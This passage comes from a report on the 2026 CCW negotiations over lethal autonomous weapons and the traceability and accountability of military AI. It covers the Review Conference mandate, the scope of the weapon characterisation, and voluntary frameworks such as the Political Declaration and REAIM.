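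The campaign for binding rules has grown. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Chair's text. By the end of the session the count was 76, including 70 CCW members. Those 70 are a majority of the membership, but under the consensus rule they cannot overrule a single objector.

Campaigners argue that accountability depends on human control. Stop Killer Robots insisted in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), which concerned the accountability clauses, that chains of command must always be human. Delivering Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep the responsible chain of command and the rule that only a human may change a weapon's targets. She also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people,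 but thought it could wait for negotiations.

The ICRC considered the July draft strong enough to start negotiations on a binding treaty. It proposed two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting the remaining ones to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Either rule would leave investigators with fewer hard cases, but a munition might still mistake a lorry for a launcher, and neither rule would require the force to record what happened. Even the clause's strongest supporters therefore asked for traceable weapons in general terms, and the ICRC's paper proposed no specific duties to keep logs.

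### What the Review Conference decided

The CCW's members met for five days in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference, which could have opened treaty negotiations. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, that called for negotiations on an instrument.

The conference agreed on a weaker mandate, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. A group of governmental experts has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

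Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were implementing the existing convention, which suggests that the same states may not soon accept outside checks on their weapons.

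States could still use the new mandate to restore the traceability clause. They could write a definition that answers Russia's and Britain's objections, for instance by requiring a force to preserve the software version, the sensor data and the identity of whoever authorised each launch. The United States might object again that IHL contains no such rule, but the mandate is to develop an instrument, which gives states more room to go beyond existing law.

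### Why decision-support systems fall outside

The Geneva talks do not cover decision-support systems as such. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Software that ranks targets does not meet this description if a person orders each strike.

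Lavender and Maven would therefore be outside any agreement based on it, because a person formally approved each target, however briefly.

The group's characterisation depends on what a system can do. Before the group adopted it, the Chair recorded that the purpose a system was designed for is irrelevant. A drone like the Kargu-2 would probably count if its software allowed autonomous attacks, even if an operator was steering it at the time. Investigators would then not have to argue about how to classify it.

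The Chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the system chooses. Under this distinction, a munition that searches farmland for anything resembling a launcher counts as autonomous.

The boundary is less clear for networks. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, whereas the adopted text requires only that they operate together. Read literally, the new wording might include a sensor or an analytical program merely because it can help an autonomous weapon find a target. Software like Maven could then become part of an autonomous weapon system if it passed targets directly to a munition that attacked without further human action. States may not have intended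 this, since the Chair said that the new wording had the same meaning as the old. Even the literal reading would exclude the more common arrangement, in which the software passes its results to a person.

### The Political Declaration, REAIM and the General Assembly

Other international texts cover military AI more broadly, including decision support. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree that military AI should operate within a responsible human chain of command and control, and that senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences.

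The declaration's approach to records closely follows the Pentagon's principle of traceability and has the same limit. A state's own defence personnel should be able to audit how engineers built a system, but nobody has to log what the system recommended before a particular strike. The declaration also gives outsiders no access and contains no commitment to investigate harm.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a general call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, under which responsibility can never pass to machines. It also calls for personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace an AI system's outputs, and for more work on traceability. Many states have therefore accepted traceability for military AI in general, although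 the Geneva group could not keep it for autonomous weapons. States found it easier to accept in a voluntary document that no opponent could block. China did not endorse the Blueprint, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the declaration from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and this one set no rules on logs, chains of command or inquiries. A UN list of draft resolutions from 2025 includes one on a much narrower subject, the risks of integrating AI into the command and control of nuclear weapons.

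None of these arrangements has inspectors, a procedure for complaints or penalties for states that ignore their commitments. The CCW has no inspectorate either, and states have given no sign that they would accept anything like the treaty body that Gubrud and Altmann's design requires. A foreign government can check whether a state has published a policy on military AI or appointed the officials it promised, but not whether a unit kept the records of a strike.
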